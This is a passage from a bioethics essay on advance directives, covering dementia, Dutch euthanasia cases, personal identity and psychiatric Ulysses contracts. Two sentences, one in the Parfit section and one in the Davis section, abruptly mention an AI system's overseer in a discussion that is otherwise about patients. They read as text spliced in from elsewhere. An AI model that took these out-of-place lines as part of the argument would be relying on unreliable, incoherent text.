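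Carter suggests a possible response for Dworkin, who spoke of acting from "genuine" preference, character or conviction. Dworkin could accept that people with dementia express values but deny that the values are really theirs. If someone took a powerful hallucinogen and announced commitments that clashed with everything they had believed the day before, few people would want to hold them to those commitments. Dementia also alters the mind, but the comparison is persuasive partly because the drug wears off and the person can then disown what they said. The woman who values her family won't return to her old outlook, and her attachment to them may have lasted for decades before she became ill. It would be odd to call that attachment inauthentic only because some of her other values have disappeared.

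It is hard to tell whether any of this helps Margo. Firlik described her mood in detail, but her happiness does not show that she valued anything in Jaworska's sense. She may have cared about painting and taken pride in it, or it may have been a soothing habit. Her carers might have found out by seeing whether she wanted to show people the pictures, or minded if someone threw them away. A surrogate who followed Jaworska would have to look for such evidence, and would find less of it as the disease advanced.

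Jaworska's approach also doesn't always favour keeping a patient alive. Someone with moderate dementia might have lost many of her old concerns but still care very much about not being a burden to her children, so her remaining values might agree with her directive. This seems to me a strength, because the approach relies on what the patient cares about instead of assuming that everyone with dementia would choose to live.

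For patients who can no longer value anything, Jaworska makes a different argument, based on how much is at stake. She imagines a woman who had only mildly preferred to die, to avoid complicating her dealings with relatives she hardly cared for. A strong interest in staying alive should outweigh that preference. More controversially, Jaworska thinks it should also outweigh a serious wish to preserve the shape of one's life, partly because the patient now has a continuing stake in her own survival. On this argument, Margo should get her antibiotics even if she values nothing.

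### Choosing without deep values

In 2004 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin offered another reply to Dworkin that requires much less of the patient. She thought autonomy matters partly because it lets people control their experiences by making choices and carrying them out. A woman who pushes away a cup of tea and reaches for the juice is exercising this control, even if nothing she values depends on the drink. As long as she can make such choices, others have a reason to protect them, even though she once had a fuller kind of autonomy.

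Even if Dworkin's defenders are right that choices expressing a person's values matter in a different way, they still have to explain why other choices count for nothing when a patient is resisting. Holding a frightened woman down for an injection is bad partly because she is trying to stop it. The consent she gave years ago doesn't remove that objection, even if it sometimes gives doctors enough reason to go ahead.

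Shiffrin's argument fits Margo's case less well than it first appears. Margo is happy, but she has made no choice about antibiotics and probably could not understand one. If she swallows the tablets willingly, her carers might treat that as a choice, much as the judge did when Mrs Bentley opened her mouth. But if she spits them out because they taste bitter, Shiffrin's argument would give her carers a reason to respect that too, although she would die of a disease they could easily cure. Protecting a contented patient's life can therefore require overriding her choices.

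### When a person with a directive wants to eat

The conflict is clearest when a person has refused food in advance and later seems to want it. In the United States, adults with capacity may legally hasten their deaths by *voluntarily stopping eating and drinking*, and they usually die within about 8 to 14 days. Some people with early dementia do this while they can still decide for themselves. One of them, Cindy, said she was giving up "a few good days to avoid bad years". She began on 28 March 2022 and died on 13 April.

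Pope and colleagues think that people like her die too soon because they don't trust others to follow a directive later, and they have some reason not to. Nora Harris, who lived in a care home in Oregon, had given her husband the power to refuse tube feeding for her, but her directive did not mention spoon-feeding. When he asked the home to stop it, a court turned him down, citing a state law that required the home to offer meals and help residents eat them. She died in 2017, eight years after her diagnosis. Any rule that protects contented patients from their directives will therefore also lead some people who have not yet lost capacity to end their lives early, while they still enjoy them.

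Pope and colleagues helped to write a more explicit form, which the Northwest Justice Project, a legal aid organisation in Washington State, publishes online. It asks people to decide what carers should do if they seem to want food or drink after it has begun to be withheld. If the person has chosen to continue withholding everything, Pope and colleagues deny that a later gesture towards a spoon cancels that decision. They argue that to revoke a directive, a person has to understand what they are revoking and that they are revoking it, and that to change their mind, they would need a new attitude or belief about surviving into advanced dementia. They quote a remark that by this time "you don't have enough mind left to change", and hold that a person who merely wants a drink meets neither condition.

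Wijsbek and Nys explain why dementia differs from, say, losing the use of one's legs. People who start to use a wheelchair often revise their view of that life because they find it better than they had feared. A person with severe dementia can't reconsider their view in this way. Den Hartogh makes the point by contrasting dementia with the conversion of Saul, who persecuted Christians before he became the apostle Paul. Paul rejected Saul's values, so nobody should use them to judge what is good for Paul. A person with dementia has lost sight of their earlier values without rejecting them, so den Hartogh thinks those values still apply.

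This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Margo revoked her directive by being happy, or that a woman revokes hers by opening her mouth, but critics of directives don't have to claim either. Dresser thought that a patient's present interests could outweigh a directive she had never revoked. Vogelstein would agree that a thirsty woman with advanced dementia isn't exercising her autonomy when she asks for water, but he denies that a decision keeps the force of autonomy once the desire behind it has permanently gone. Not having enough mind left is also a reason for others to be careful about holding a woman with severe dementia to a promise she made to herself, because she can't think again, as a capable person can when her promise was foolish.

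According to Pope and colleagues, a gesture by someone who lacks capacity has no legal effect on a directive in most American states. In the other states, they suggest adding a *Ulysses clause* that tells carers to ignore such gestures. English judges have been less willing to allow this, and did not let the woman with anorexia rule out any later change of mind.

The new form also offers a compromise called *minimal comfort feeding*. Carers give only as much food and drink as the patient needs to avoid the discomfort of hunger or thirst. Patients who get as much as they comfortably want may live for months or years, whereas those on minimal feeding survive for weeks or a few months. Pope and colleagues believe this avoids the conflict between the earlier and later self, because it meets the later self's needs. It does relieve her thirst, and carers don't have to refuse water to someone who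 is asking for it. But if she enjoys her life, minimal feeding makes that life much shorter, so it avoids the conflict only if losing that time does her no harm, which Dresser and Jaworska would both dispute.

### A Dutch doctor on trial

Dutch courts have considered a much more drastic kind of directive, in which a patient asked a doctor to end her life. Wijsbek and Nys call her Mrs Cornel, a pseudonym. Her mother had died with dementia after twelve years in a nursing home, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. In October 2012 doctors told Mrs Cornel that she had it too. She soon wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still passably conscious". She definitely did not want to go into a home for people with dementia.

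In January 2015 she replaced the opening sentence with one asking for euthanasia when she thought the time was right. The change caused a lot of trouble later because she could be read as reserving the decision for herself. A geriatrician had told her that the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm their wish before a doctor acted, and Wijsbek and Nys think this probably explains the change. She also signed a standard form accepting the risk that a doctor might act on her request after she had changed her mind.

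By January 2016 her family doctor thought she no longer had capacity to decide about euthanasia, and in March she moved into a nursing home. She thought the other residents were schoolchildren, gave them tasks and became upset when they would not obey. She hit and bit staff who stepped in. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. She was calm on most mornings, but she cried a lot, and up to twenty times a day she said that she wanted to die. Yet when the home's geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked Mrs Cornel on three occasions whether to help her die, she never said yes, and she said that this would be going too far.

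Arends consulted the family, the staff and two independent doctors, who agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had arisen. In April 2016, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, and later injected another dose. While Arends was injecting the drug that would put her into a coma, Mrs Cornel half rose. Her son-in-law laid her back down, and Arends injected the rest. Arends first reported the movement as physical resistance but interpreted it as a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

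Dutch doctors must report every case of euthanasia to a regional review committee, which checks whether they met the legal requirements. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, explain that adverse findings are unusual. In 2018, for example, the committees found that doctors had failed to meet the requirements in six of 6,126 cases. In Arends's case, the committee thought the directive was too ambiguous to act on and that she should have stopped when her patient sat up. A medical disciplinary court also found the directive ambiguous and thought she should have tried to discuss the euthanasia with Mrs Cornel. But Arends had consulted widely and been open about what she did, so the court gave her a warning, the lightest penalty it had.

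Prosecutors then charged her with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. On 11 September 2019 the district court in The Hague acquitted her. The judges read the directive alongside what Mrs Cornel had told her doctors and family over several years, and decided that her wish was clear. They saw no sense in requiring her to confirm it, since she could not understand her illness or what euthanasia was. Prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, in a proceeding that could not affect the acquittal. The court upheld the decision in April 2020.

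Wijsbek and Nys defend this result, though they sympathise with people who feel that killing someone who doesn't know she is about to die "smacks of murder". They argue mainly that Mrs Cornel's directive and her condition supported the same decision. She had asked not to live like this, and she was miserable. She was therefore very different from Margo, and people misunderstand the case when they cite it as proof that a directive can prevail over a contented patient. Her own words are also weaker evidence than either side might like. If her refusals didn't count because she could not understand the question, it is hard to see how her twenty daily requests to die could count as decisions. Her distress is better evidence, because a person can suffer without understanding why.

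Wijsbek and Nys are more critical of Dworkin, who ranked critical interests above experiential ones in every conflict and did not distinguish between killing patients and letting them die. They think that treating Margo against her directive would violate her autonomy, but that declining to kill her would not, because nobody has a right to be killed by a doctor. Under the directive Dworkin imagined, her doctors would therefore have to withhold the antibiotics but would have no duty to give her a lethal injection. Wijsbek and Nys accept that a doctor who received a request for such an injection from a contented patient would face a painful dilemma.

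The distinction is useful, and it fits the way many doctors feel. But Wijsbek and Nys support the part about antibiotics by claiming that pleasant experiences give a patient no interest in living on unless she has made them part of what she values. I find this hard to believe. If Margo would enjoy painting tomorrow, she seems to lose something by dying tonight, even if she can't imagine tomorrow. Without that claim, her doctors would be letting her lose a good deal for the sake of her earlier decision, which was already the drawback of Dworkin's verdict.

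### Advance requests for assisted dying

Dutch law allows a doctor to perform euthanasia on a patient who has lost capacity if the patient requested it in writing while she had capacity and was at least 16. The doctor must also believe that the patient is suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Asscher and van de Vathorst point out that an apparently happy person with advanced dementia therefore can't receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, whatever she wrote. They would like the law to be different. They think a person writing a directive should consider that she might end up happy, and that others should follow her decision if she still prefers to die. They expect that many Dutch doctors would object. Before the trial, 220 Dutch doctors had placed a newspaper advertisement saying that they would never perform euthanasia on someone who was unaware of it.

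Cases like Mrs Cornel's remain rare. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examines fourteen in which Dutch doctors considered acting on a directive and, in seven, decided against it. The doctors checked whether the patient's condition matched what she had written, but they also tried to work out what she wanted now, whether she was suffering and what else might help, and they looked to other people to confirm their judgment. Specialists disagree about some aspects of such cases. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, de Boer, Coers and colleagues (2025) put eleven statements to thirty experts in medicine, ethics and law, who reached consensus on seven after three rounds.

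Quebec has more recently authorised advance requests, and its health ministry published a guide for patients and their families in October 2024. Pope and colleagues describe these requests as mainly for people determined not to live into late-stage dementia.

In the United States, by contrast, every jurisdiction that permitted medical aid in dying in 2025 required a terminal illness and a request made at the time by a patient with capacity, which rules out almost anyone with advanced dementia. Legislators in Maine and Oregon had considered bills to allow advance requests, but none became law. Americans can still refuse treatment in advance, and Pope and colleagues argue that this right covers spoon-feeding, although most state statutes don't mention it. An American with Margo's directive could therefore ask her doctors to withhold antibiotics and perhaps food, however happy she had become,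 but no doctor could lawfully carry out her request to be killed.

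## Does it matter whether the later self is the same person?

Dworkin assumed that a woman who develops dementia is still the woman who signed the directive. Her family may say that she is "a different person" now, but they rarely mean it literally. If it were literally true, the directive would be about somebody else, and the signer's right to shape her own life would give it no authority.

"The same person" can mean two things. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, describe Jane, who finds a photograph of a girl at a piano and learns that the girl is her grandmother. At twelve the girl dreamt of being a musician, but she went into medicine, and her height, her looks and many of her beliefs have changed since she was a girl. These are *qualitative* changes, which are changes in what she is like. But the girl and the grandmother are *numerically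 identical*, which means that they are one individual at two times. The dispute about dementia is whether a qualitative change can be so large that one individual ceases to exist and another takes her place.

### Memory, intention and character

On one account, a person lasts as long as their body does. The usual objection is a case in which a surgeon moves one woman's brain into another woman's body. Most people think the survivor is the woman whose brain was moved. Biological accounts avoid the objection by treating each of us as a living human animal, brain included. If these accounts are right, someone who develops dementia is still the same person, because the same animal is still alive.

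Psychological accounts make identity depend on a person's mental life. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, worked out the version that matters most here, which distinguishes two relations between a person's past and present. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, many or few, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a trait of character. *Continuity* consists of a chain of such links. A man may remember nothing of a particular day in his twenties, but if on every day since then he could remember the day before, his memory is continuous.

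Parfit thought there was no deep fact, beyond physical and psychological links, that makes an old woman and a young one the same person. He called this the Complex View, and later the Reductionist View. He compared people with nations. The Norman Conquest weakened some of the continuities that made up England, and a historian who knows which ones were weakened, and by how much, has nothing more to find out about whether the nation survived.

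### A stranger's instructions

Dresser used this theory against advance directives. The law lets a patient's past preferences govern her care because it assumes that she is the same person who stated them. If almost no connectedness or continuity remains, that assumption may be false. There would then be "no particular reason" why the person who wrote the directive, rather than anyone else, should decide what happens to the patient. Nor would there be a good reason to make the patient bear a loss for the sake of someone who no longer exists.

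According to *Descendants and Advance Directives*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan labelled this "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem". The force of the argument is clear from Buchanan's label. If Margo is a new person, then the person who wrote her directive is ordering other people to let a stranger die, rather than refusing treatment for herself.

Whether dementia ever does this is much less clear. Alzheimer's disease usually progresses over years, and a patient changes very little from one day to the next. DeGrazia suggested that someone who can't remember her earlier life at all would probably still be linked to it by overlapping chains of memory. So continuity may last long after most of the direct connections have gone. In the final stages the chain of memory may break too, although some character traits may survive.

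The answer depends on how much continuity identity requires. Buchanan and his co-author Dan Brock, whom Gligorov and Vitrano quote, favoured a low threshold. On that view, brain damage would rarely, if ever, replace one person with another, because damage severe enough to destroy the first person would leave a being who was not a person. A high threshold would make Dresser's argument apply more often. But if the woman in the care home is a new person, it is hard to see why she should be living on the earlier person's savings, or why the earlier person's husband should have any special duty to visit her.

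### When the patient is no longer a person

Buchanan and Brock were using "person" in the narrower sense it has in this debate, to mean a being with certain mental capacities, such as self-consciousness or the ability to reason. Some philosophers think that people with very severe dementia no longer qualify. It might seem to follow that a patient who isn't a person can't be the same person as anybody, and so can't be the same individual as before.

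As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, DeGrazia found a gap in this reasoning. It works only if we are *essentially* persons, meaning that none of us could exist without being one. A girl stops being a child without ceasing to exist, because childhood is only a stage of her life, and being a person might also be a stage. If we are fundamentally living animals, or conscious minds of some simpler kind, then a woman could lose the capacities of a person and still be the individual who signed the directive. This objection undermines a quick argument for Dresser's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Someone who holds a psychological account can still say that such a drastic loss probably ends one individual's existence, whatever we essentially are.

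Buchanan and Brock thought a directive could have authority even then. They agreed with Dresser that nobody may take over another person's affairs. But in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988), Buchanan had argued that severe dementia can destroy some of the preconditions for being a person, in which case doctors do not have to choose between one person's wishes and another's life. He and Brock held that the earlier person has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to a successor who is not a person, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses.

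The comparison with a corpse is the weak part of this argument. Following a person's instructions for their corpse does not harm the corpse, but a patient who is no longer a person may still enjoy music and feel pain. Property rights over conscious creatures usually have limits for this reason. A dog's owner may decide much about its life, but he may not let it die of an infection because he finds old dogs undignified. Buchanan and Brock's proposal also does not apply when the patient is still a person, and Jaworska would say that this includes anyone who can still value things.

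Persad (2018), in *Authority without identity*, tries to do without that restriction. He accepts Dresser's premise that dementia produces a new individual, but argues that the earlier one still has a claim to the body because she lived in it first. People seem to keep rights over body parts they no longer feel or use. A man whose arm goes numb after a stroke still has a right to it, and an organ donor can choose who receives her kidney after it has left her body. Many people also believe that the dead can refuse to donate, even though a stranger may die as a result.

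Persad mainly tests his view with a variation on the brain transplant, in which Julia's brain ends up in the body of Mary Frances, who had explicitly refused to let anyone use her body in this way. He thinks Mary Frances plausibly retains some right over the body even though she no longer exists and Julia now lives in it. That may be true, but it is much harder to believe that the hospital should therefore withhold antibiotics from Julia. Persad admits that his view can justify causing the death of someone with full moral status against her will, and that this is difficult to accept. He also defends a more modest conclusion, which covers only directives that would not cause death or that concern a patient who is no longer a person. This is more believable, but it leaves out the part of his argument that went beyond Buchanan and Brock.

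### Reasons to care about one's future

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan assumes that even a patient with advanced dementia is still the same individual, and asks how much reason her earlier and later selves have to care about each other.

Most people are especially concerned about what will happen to themselves, and assume they ought to care equally about their whole future. McMahan argues that within a single life this concern should weaken as the psychological ties weaken. Dennis McKerlie notes the resemblance to Parfit's views, though the two differ in important ways. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that he will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He has far fewer psychological connections to the man who will suffer the later pain, and concludes that it can't be irrational to care less about that pain.

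McMahan applies his version to a woman who has spent her life on creative intellectual work and is in the very early stages of Alzheimer's disease. She thinks living on with dementia would be degrading and worse than ceasing to exist. Later she will have only slight ties to her earlier self, so a conflict between the two will resemble one between separate beings. McMahan nevertheless sides with the earlier self. Her part of the life is much longer and more unified, and he calls her the "higher self". He also doubts that a patient with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live.

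In *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Ott (2009) argues against McMahan that if the ties are so weak that the patient's future matters less, they should also be too weak to give the earlier woman much authority over the patient. McMahan could answer that he is relying on the strong ties within the earlier life, not on those between that life and the dementia. But he would then have to explain why a completed life gains or loses from what happens afterwards. This returns to Dworkin's example of the sailor and his boat, and to the doubts about whether the boat is a fair comparison.

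DeGrazia proposed that a person can strengthen her reasons for concern about her future with dementia by seeing that period as a true stage in her life story. Jaworska finds this odd, because people can choose their projects and to some extent their friends, but reason is supposed to require concern for one's own future. If a woman deludedly included a neighbour in her life story, the neighbour's toothache would still not be her own.

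Jaworska also rejects McMahan's verdict, though she accepts most of his description. She thinks that even if the patient is no longer a person and has hardly any ties to her earlier self, the patient's interest in surviving outweighs the earlier woman's interest in how her life story ends. Comparing what each of them stands to lose seems a better way to argue about Margo than deciding who she is. Someone could accept this comparison whether they think Margo is the person who wrote the directive, think she is that person's successor, or think the question has no answer.

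### The Russian and his wife

Toomey argues in *As Long As I'm Me* (2021) that bioethicists have relied too much on capacity when they ask who may decide for people with dementia, because the right to dispose of property depends on identity. Parfit's example of the young Russian also concerns property. Before inheriting his estates, the Russian signs them away, and his wife promises to refuse if he later asks to keep them. In middle age he does ask, and he has full capacity throughout.

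Parfit wanted to explain how the Russian's wife could be right to refuse him. He points out that someone who receives a promise can ordinarily release the person who made it. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may ignore his begging, but only because addiction clouds his judgment. If his judgment were clear, he could waive the promise, whatever it said. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The middle-aged Russian is sober and thinking clearly, so he ought to be able to release his wife from her promise.

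If she accepts all this, her only way out is to believe that he isn't the man she made the promise to. She loved and married a young socialist, and she may regard the cynical landowner as a later self who has replaced him. Her promise would then resemble a promise to look after the children of a man who has since died, and nobody could release her from it. Parfit thought this view was plausible but did not claim that she must hold it. In 1973 he had stressed that his theory of identity makes such moral claims more plausible but does not entail them.

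He also noticed an asymmetry between making a promise and receiving one. A man can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, just as he can promise to help the friend's children. It is more doubtful whether he can promise that all his own later selves will help, because people can only bind themselves.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this asymmetry to criticize the story. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. He was entitled to give away only what he himself would own, and he wouldn't need his wife's help to protect that gift, since the landowner who wants to revoke it would be someone else. Parfit needs the two men to be different people for the purposes of the wife's promise but the same person for the purposes of owning the land.

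Beck also objects that the wife has presumably changed too in twenty years or so, and if she is a later self, she didn't make the promise. She may even be the young man's widow rather than the landowner's wife, because she married the young man and a later self has replaced him. And the landowner has lost his socialism but kept his memories, most of his character and his other projects. The promise was to the whole man, so if enough of him is left for her to owe him something, there may be enough left for him to release her. Beck says that whether these cancel out "is anybody's guess".

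The joke about the widow is unfair to Parfit, who said only that a change of self is like death in some ways. The point about the land is more serious, because the story treats the wife's loyalty and the young man's right to the land as one question. She may have a real reason to be loyal to the young man, as widows have to the dead, but it doesn't follow that he had a right to dispose of the older man's property. Treating the two men as separate selves therefore gives the older man a reason to complain, even if it also gives his wife a reason to refuse him. Dresser, who retells the story in a footnote, asks whether the wife should be bound to someone who no longer exists when her present husband has a strong interest in the matter.

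Much of the sympathy for the wife may have nothing to do with identity. In the 1973 version, the young man asks her to regard her future husband "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, he says "only as his *corrupted* later self", which tells readers which of the two men has the better values. Suppose instead that a young nobleman who despises the peasants makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and in middle age he becomes a socialist and begs her to release him. His character has changed just as much, so she has the same reason to think that the man she promised is gone. Yet it would be strange to praise her for keeping the land from the peasants out of loyalty to the young man.

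In his book, Parfit also argues for protecting later selves from earlier ones. He describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit writes that future selves, like future generations, can't vote or defend themselves, and that it is wrong to do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people. A young man who gives away an older man's house might be wronging him in this way.

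### People who change a little at a time

Few people change as sharply as the Russian, and most keep their capacity while they change. Gligorov and Vitrano describe Jenny, who at eighteen clearly remembers being twelve and has many of the same goals. At thirty-five she remembers being eighteen vividly, though her attitudes have changed a good deal, and she can barely remember her early adolescence. She is similar to her eighteen-year-old self, who was similar to her twelve-year-old self, but she may have very little in common with the twelve-year-old, even though there was no birthday when one Jenny replaced another.

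Gligorov and Vitrano therefore suggest that doctors ignore identity and ask how psychologically similar a patient is to the author of her directive. If the two are different enough, others should question the directive and perhaps set it aside. This avoids the metaphysics, but it needs a threshold for similarity and a reason why difference should count against the earlier wishes. A religious convert may be less like her former self than a patient with mild dementia is. Doctors follow the convert's new wishes because she has the capacity to decide, and they would do so even if she had hardly changed.

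Parfit accepts that obligations can weaken by degrees. He imagines a ninety-year-old man, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment, and that commitments may similarly weaken as the person who made them changes. But the example involves seventy years and an exceptional life. Parfit thinks the loss is small over shorter periods, and that a person's connections to himself tomorrow might not be much closer than his connections to himself next year.

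An overseer who has worked with an AI system for eight months is well within that range. They remember making their early judgments, have much the same character, and are probably still carrying out plans they had when they started. Nobody could reasonably dismiss the early judgments as a stranger's, or protect them as the last wishes of someone who is gone. If the change had taken thirty years, the connections would be weaker, which would reduce both the earlier self's claim to govern the later one and the later self's standing to cancel what the earlier one had arranged. Counting surviving memories could not settle which of these mattered more. In the Russian's case, it seems much more important to know whether he had learned something about farming that made him doubt his plan, or had simply come to enjoy being rich.

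## When may people bind a later self who objects?

Parfit's Russian asked his wife to refuse him because he expected to change. Social scientists call this kind of planning *precommitment*, and the political theorist Jon Elster gave an influential account of it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). For Elster, people bind themselves when they change something outside their own heads now to make it more likely that they will act in a certain way later. A woman who wants to stop smoking binds herself if she bets a friend £500 that she will last the month, but not if she merely resolves to stop. Making the bet also has to be easier than stopping without it, or she would have no use for the bet.

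Many of these devices leave the later self free to choose. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) mentions Elster's example of a lecherous academic who takes his wife to a faculty party to discourage himself from drinking and flirting. He can still flirt, though the consequences would be worse with his wife there. Ulysses arranged a stronger constraint, because other people had to watch him ask for release and refuse him.

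The economist Thomas Schelling asked what those other people should do. In a 1982 lecture on self-command, he recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to, but few viewers would want the sailors to let go. Schelling also described a clinic in Denver for people addicted to cocaine. A patient could leave the clinic a letter confessing to the addiction, addressed perhaps to their medical licensing board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter.

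Courts enforce promises people make to others, but rarely promises they make to themselves. Schelling thought lawmakers had overlooked a real need for a way to make such promises binding, yet he did not conclude that courts should always side with the self who planned ahead. For example, a pregnant woman might ask her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic whatever she says during labour, and then plead for it. By then she knows how much labour hurts, which she could only guess when she made the request. Her obstetrician would need a reason to prefer the earlier request other than that it came first.

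### Why this is harder to justify than a living will

A living will takes effect once the patient can no longer decide, but people often want a Ulysses contract to take effect sooner, while they still have capacity. Someone who writes a *self-binding directive*, the psychiatric form of Ulysses contract, is also asking doctors to detain and medicate a patient who objects, whereas an advance refusal only requires doctors to withhold treatment.

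A patient can get out of an earlier commitment by regretting it, even though a company can't get out of a contract that way. *Binding Future Selves* (2014) points out that contract law makes little allowance for regret, but that courts have sometimes hesitated to enforce agreements about matters of great personal significance. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), for example, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce an agreement about frozen embryos that would have made a man a father against his will. Agreeing to a stay on a locked ward is more like that agreement than like a commercial contract.

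### How a directive would work for P

Gergel and Owen describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder who has been in hospital about twenty times. During manic episodes, which last a few months each, he has let strangers into his home and challenged crack dealers in the street. In one, he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family often notice an episode starting and tell his doctors. But at that point P resists treatment and seems to be in control, so the doctors wait until he is much worse. When he is well, he asks them to step in earlier, even though he hates compulsory treatment.

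English law made no provision for this when Gergel and Owen wrote. They proposed the following procedure:

1. P writes the directive while he is well, together with a clinician who knows his history. Someone checks that he has capacity and is under no pressure, and the clinician has to agree that the treatment he requests is suitable.
2. He lists the signs that an episode is starting. P's include fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can say how many signs must appear before anyone acts.
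3. When the signs appear, his clinical team offers him the treatment he chose. If he accepts, nobody has to force him.
4. If he refuses, clinicians immediately assess whether he has the capacity to decide about treatment. They have to take his list of signs into account.
5. If they find that he lacks capacity, they detain him and treat him as the directive says, unless new clinical information gives them a reason not to. A tribunal or court oversees this, as it does for other detained patients.
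6. P can also suggest how long treatment should last and how to tell that he has recovered, which guides the clinicians without binding them.
7. He can change or revoke the directive at any time when he has capacity, and only then.

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, call a directive like this *capacity-sensitive*, because it overrides only refusals made without capacity. A *capacity-insensitive* directive would override capable refusals too. Gergel and Owen's version therefore seems to avoid the hardest question, which is whether a directive may override a capable refusal. Gergel and Owen cite research in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. These patients often regained capacity in about a month.

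However, those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, and P wants help before he is that ill. Someone in early mania may argue fluently and give reasons for everything. An assessor who has just met P might see only a confident man with travel plans, whereas the directive would show how unusual this was for him. That is a good reason to let assessors read it. But if they treated his list of signs as proof of incapacity, P could lose the right to refuse treatment when another patient in the same condition would keep it. He would then have bound a later self who might still have capacity.

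### Respecting a person over time

Davis directly defended binding such a person. In 2008 he argued that doctors don't respect a patient's autonomy just by obeying the patient's past wishes, or just by obeying their current ones. The patient will live for a long time with the consequences of being treated or not, so respecting their autonomy means helping them to shape their circumstances as they wish over that time. P objects to early treatment only during an episode. Before it he wants the treatment, and afterwards he wishes he had received it.

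Davis's argument explains why the doctors who accepted J.S.'s refusal seem to have failed him, since he later begged for another chance to take part in the trial. It also answers Dresser's complaint about serving interests that a patient no longer has, because P will regain his within months. But it doesn't support Margo's directive, because she will never return to her earlier outlook. It also doesn't help the Russian's wife, or anyone who wants to hold an overseer to early judgments that the overseer has permanently abandoned.

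Going by a person's wishes over time may also justify too much. Suppose a man regrets every Sunday that he went out on Saturday night. He asks his brother to lock him in, then on Saturday demands to be let out. His wishes over the whole week favour the locked door, but most people would think his brother should open it. The low stakes may not explain this, since Dworkin would have given blood to a capable Jehovah's Witness who asked for it to save his life, even if the Witness was going to be appalled the next day.

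Comparing how long each wish lasts would also give an odd result for someone who is manic for most of the year, since the manic wishes would last longest. Davis could reply that the person's own ranking of their wishes matters more than how long each one lasts. He would then have to explain why doctors should trust the ranking the person made when well, probably by pointing to what mania does to judgment.

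### Acting before a relapse

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, focus on the period between remission and relapse, which they call *spiralling*. They borrow Spellecy's example of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Her medication works well, but after a long time without a relapse she decides she no longer needs it. She grows distrustful and begins to hear voices. She disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to hospital. Standing and Lawlor would let doctors enforce a contract while Lucy was spiralling, even if she passed the usual test of capacity. They offer four arguments, which they want readers to weigh together.

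Standing and Lawlor point out that capacity comes in degrees, so Lucy may pass the test but still have less capacity than when she signed. That is true, but it is little reason by itself to bind her. Most people decide less well when they are tired, and we don't hold them to what they decided when rested. Standing and Lawlor also suggest that a contract could be a reason to set the threshold for capacity higher than usual. That seems more promising to me, since Lucy's history shows how much can go wrong. However, it would mean treating her as incapable of this decision, so doctors would no longer be overriding a capable refusal.

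Standing and Lawlor also think doctors should prefer whichever decision best fits what the person finds meaningful. Lucy's contract might protect the work and friendships that her refusal puts at risk. But capable people may neglect what matters most to them, and doctors don't usually get to correct this, so the argument depends on Lucy having asked for their help.

Standing and Lawlor use a well-known example in their argument about temporary restraint. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a passer-by can't warn him. The passer-by may grab him, but must let him go once it is clear he knows about the damage. Standing and Lawlor think doctors with a spiralling patient are in a similar position. The doctors can't tell whether she has really changed her mind, so they may treat her, and once she is stable she can cancel the contract.

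The comparison works well for a short delay but is less convincing for weeks of medication. The passer-by only has to ask the man what he knows, while Lucy's doctors would change her state of mind before asking her. They may have no better way to find out, but medicating her for weeks is a much bigger intrusion than holding someone's arm.

Standing and Lawlor's remaining argument is that leaving Lucy alone could be neglect, as wrong as doing harm. They reason that doctors have a duty of care, and that Lucy is relying on them because she foresaw this situation. Doctors may think instead that forcing treatment on her would wrong her, whereas refusing to act would only let an illness take its course. Standing and Lawlor admit that their argument by itself might produce only a stalemate between two wrongs.

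Standing and Lawlor argue that nobody should reject all Ulysses contracts. They imagine a modern Ulysses tied to the mast of a ship with an autopilot. A controller on shore can release him by radio, but has agreed not to until the ship is out of danger. Ulysses calmly explains that he understands the risk and could not think of a better death. He might well pass a capacity test, but they think it would be extreme to release him.

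I agree that Ulysses should be kept tied to the mast, but his case is unusually favourable to binding because an hour of restraint saves his life. Lucy might lose several weeks of freedom to avoid a relapse that her doctors think likely. The balance may still favour treatment, depending on how reliably her doctors can predict the relapse and how much damage it would do.

### The appeal to an authentic self

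P's family think he is himself when he is well and call him a "different person" when he is manic. P says that he crosses a bridge in his mind to where he is "no longer rational". Kay Jamison, an American psychiatrist with bipolar disorder, survived a lithium overdose and later wrote an agreement asking for hospital treatment and electroconvulsive therapy, even if she was unwilling. In such cases it is natural to say that doctors who enforce a directive are obeying the real person and overriding the illness.

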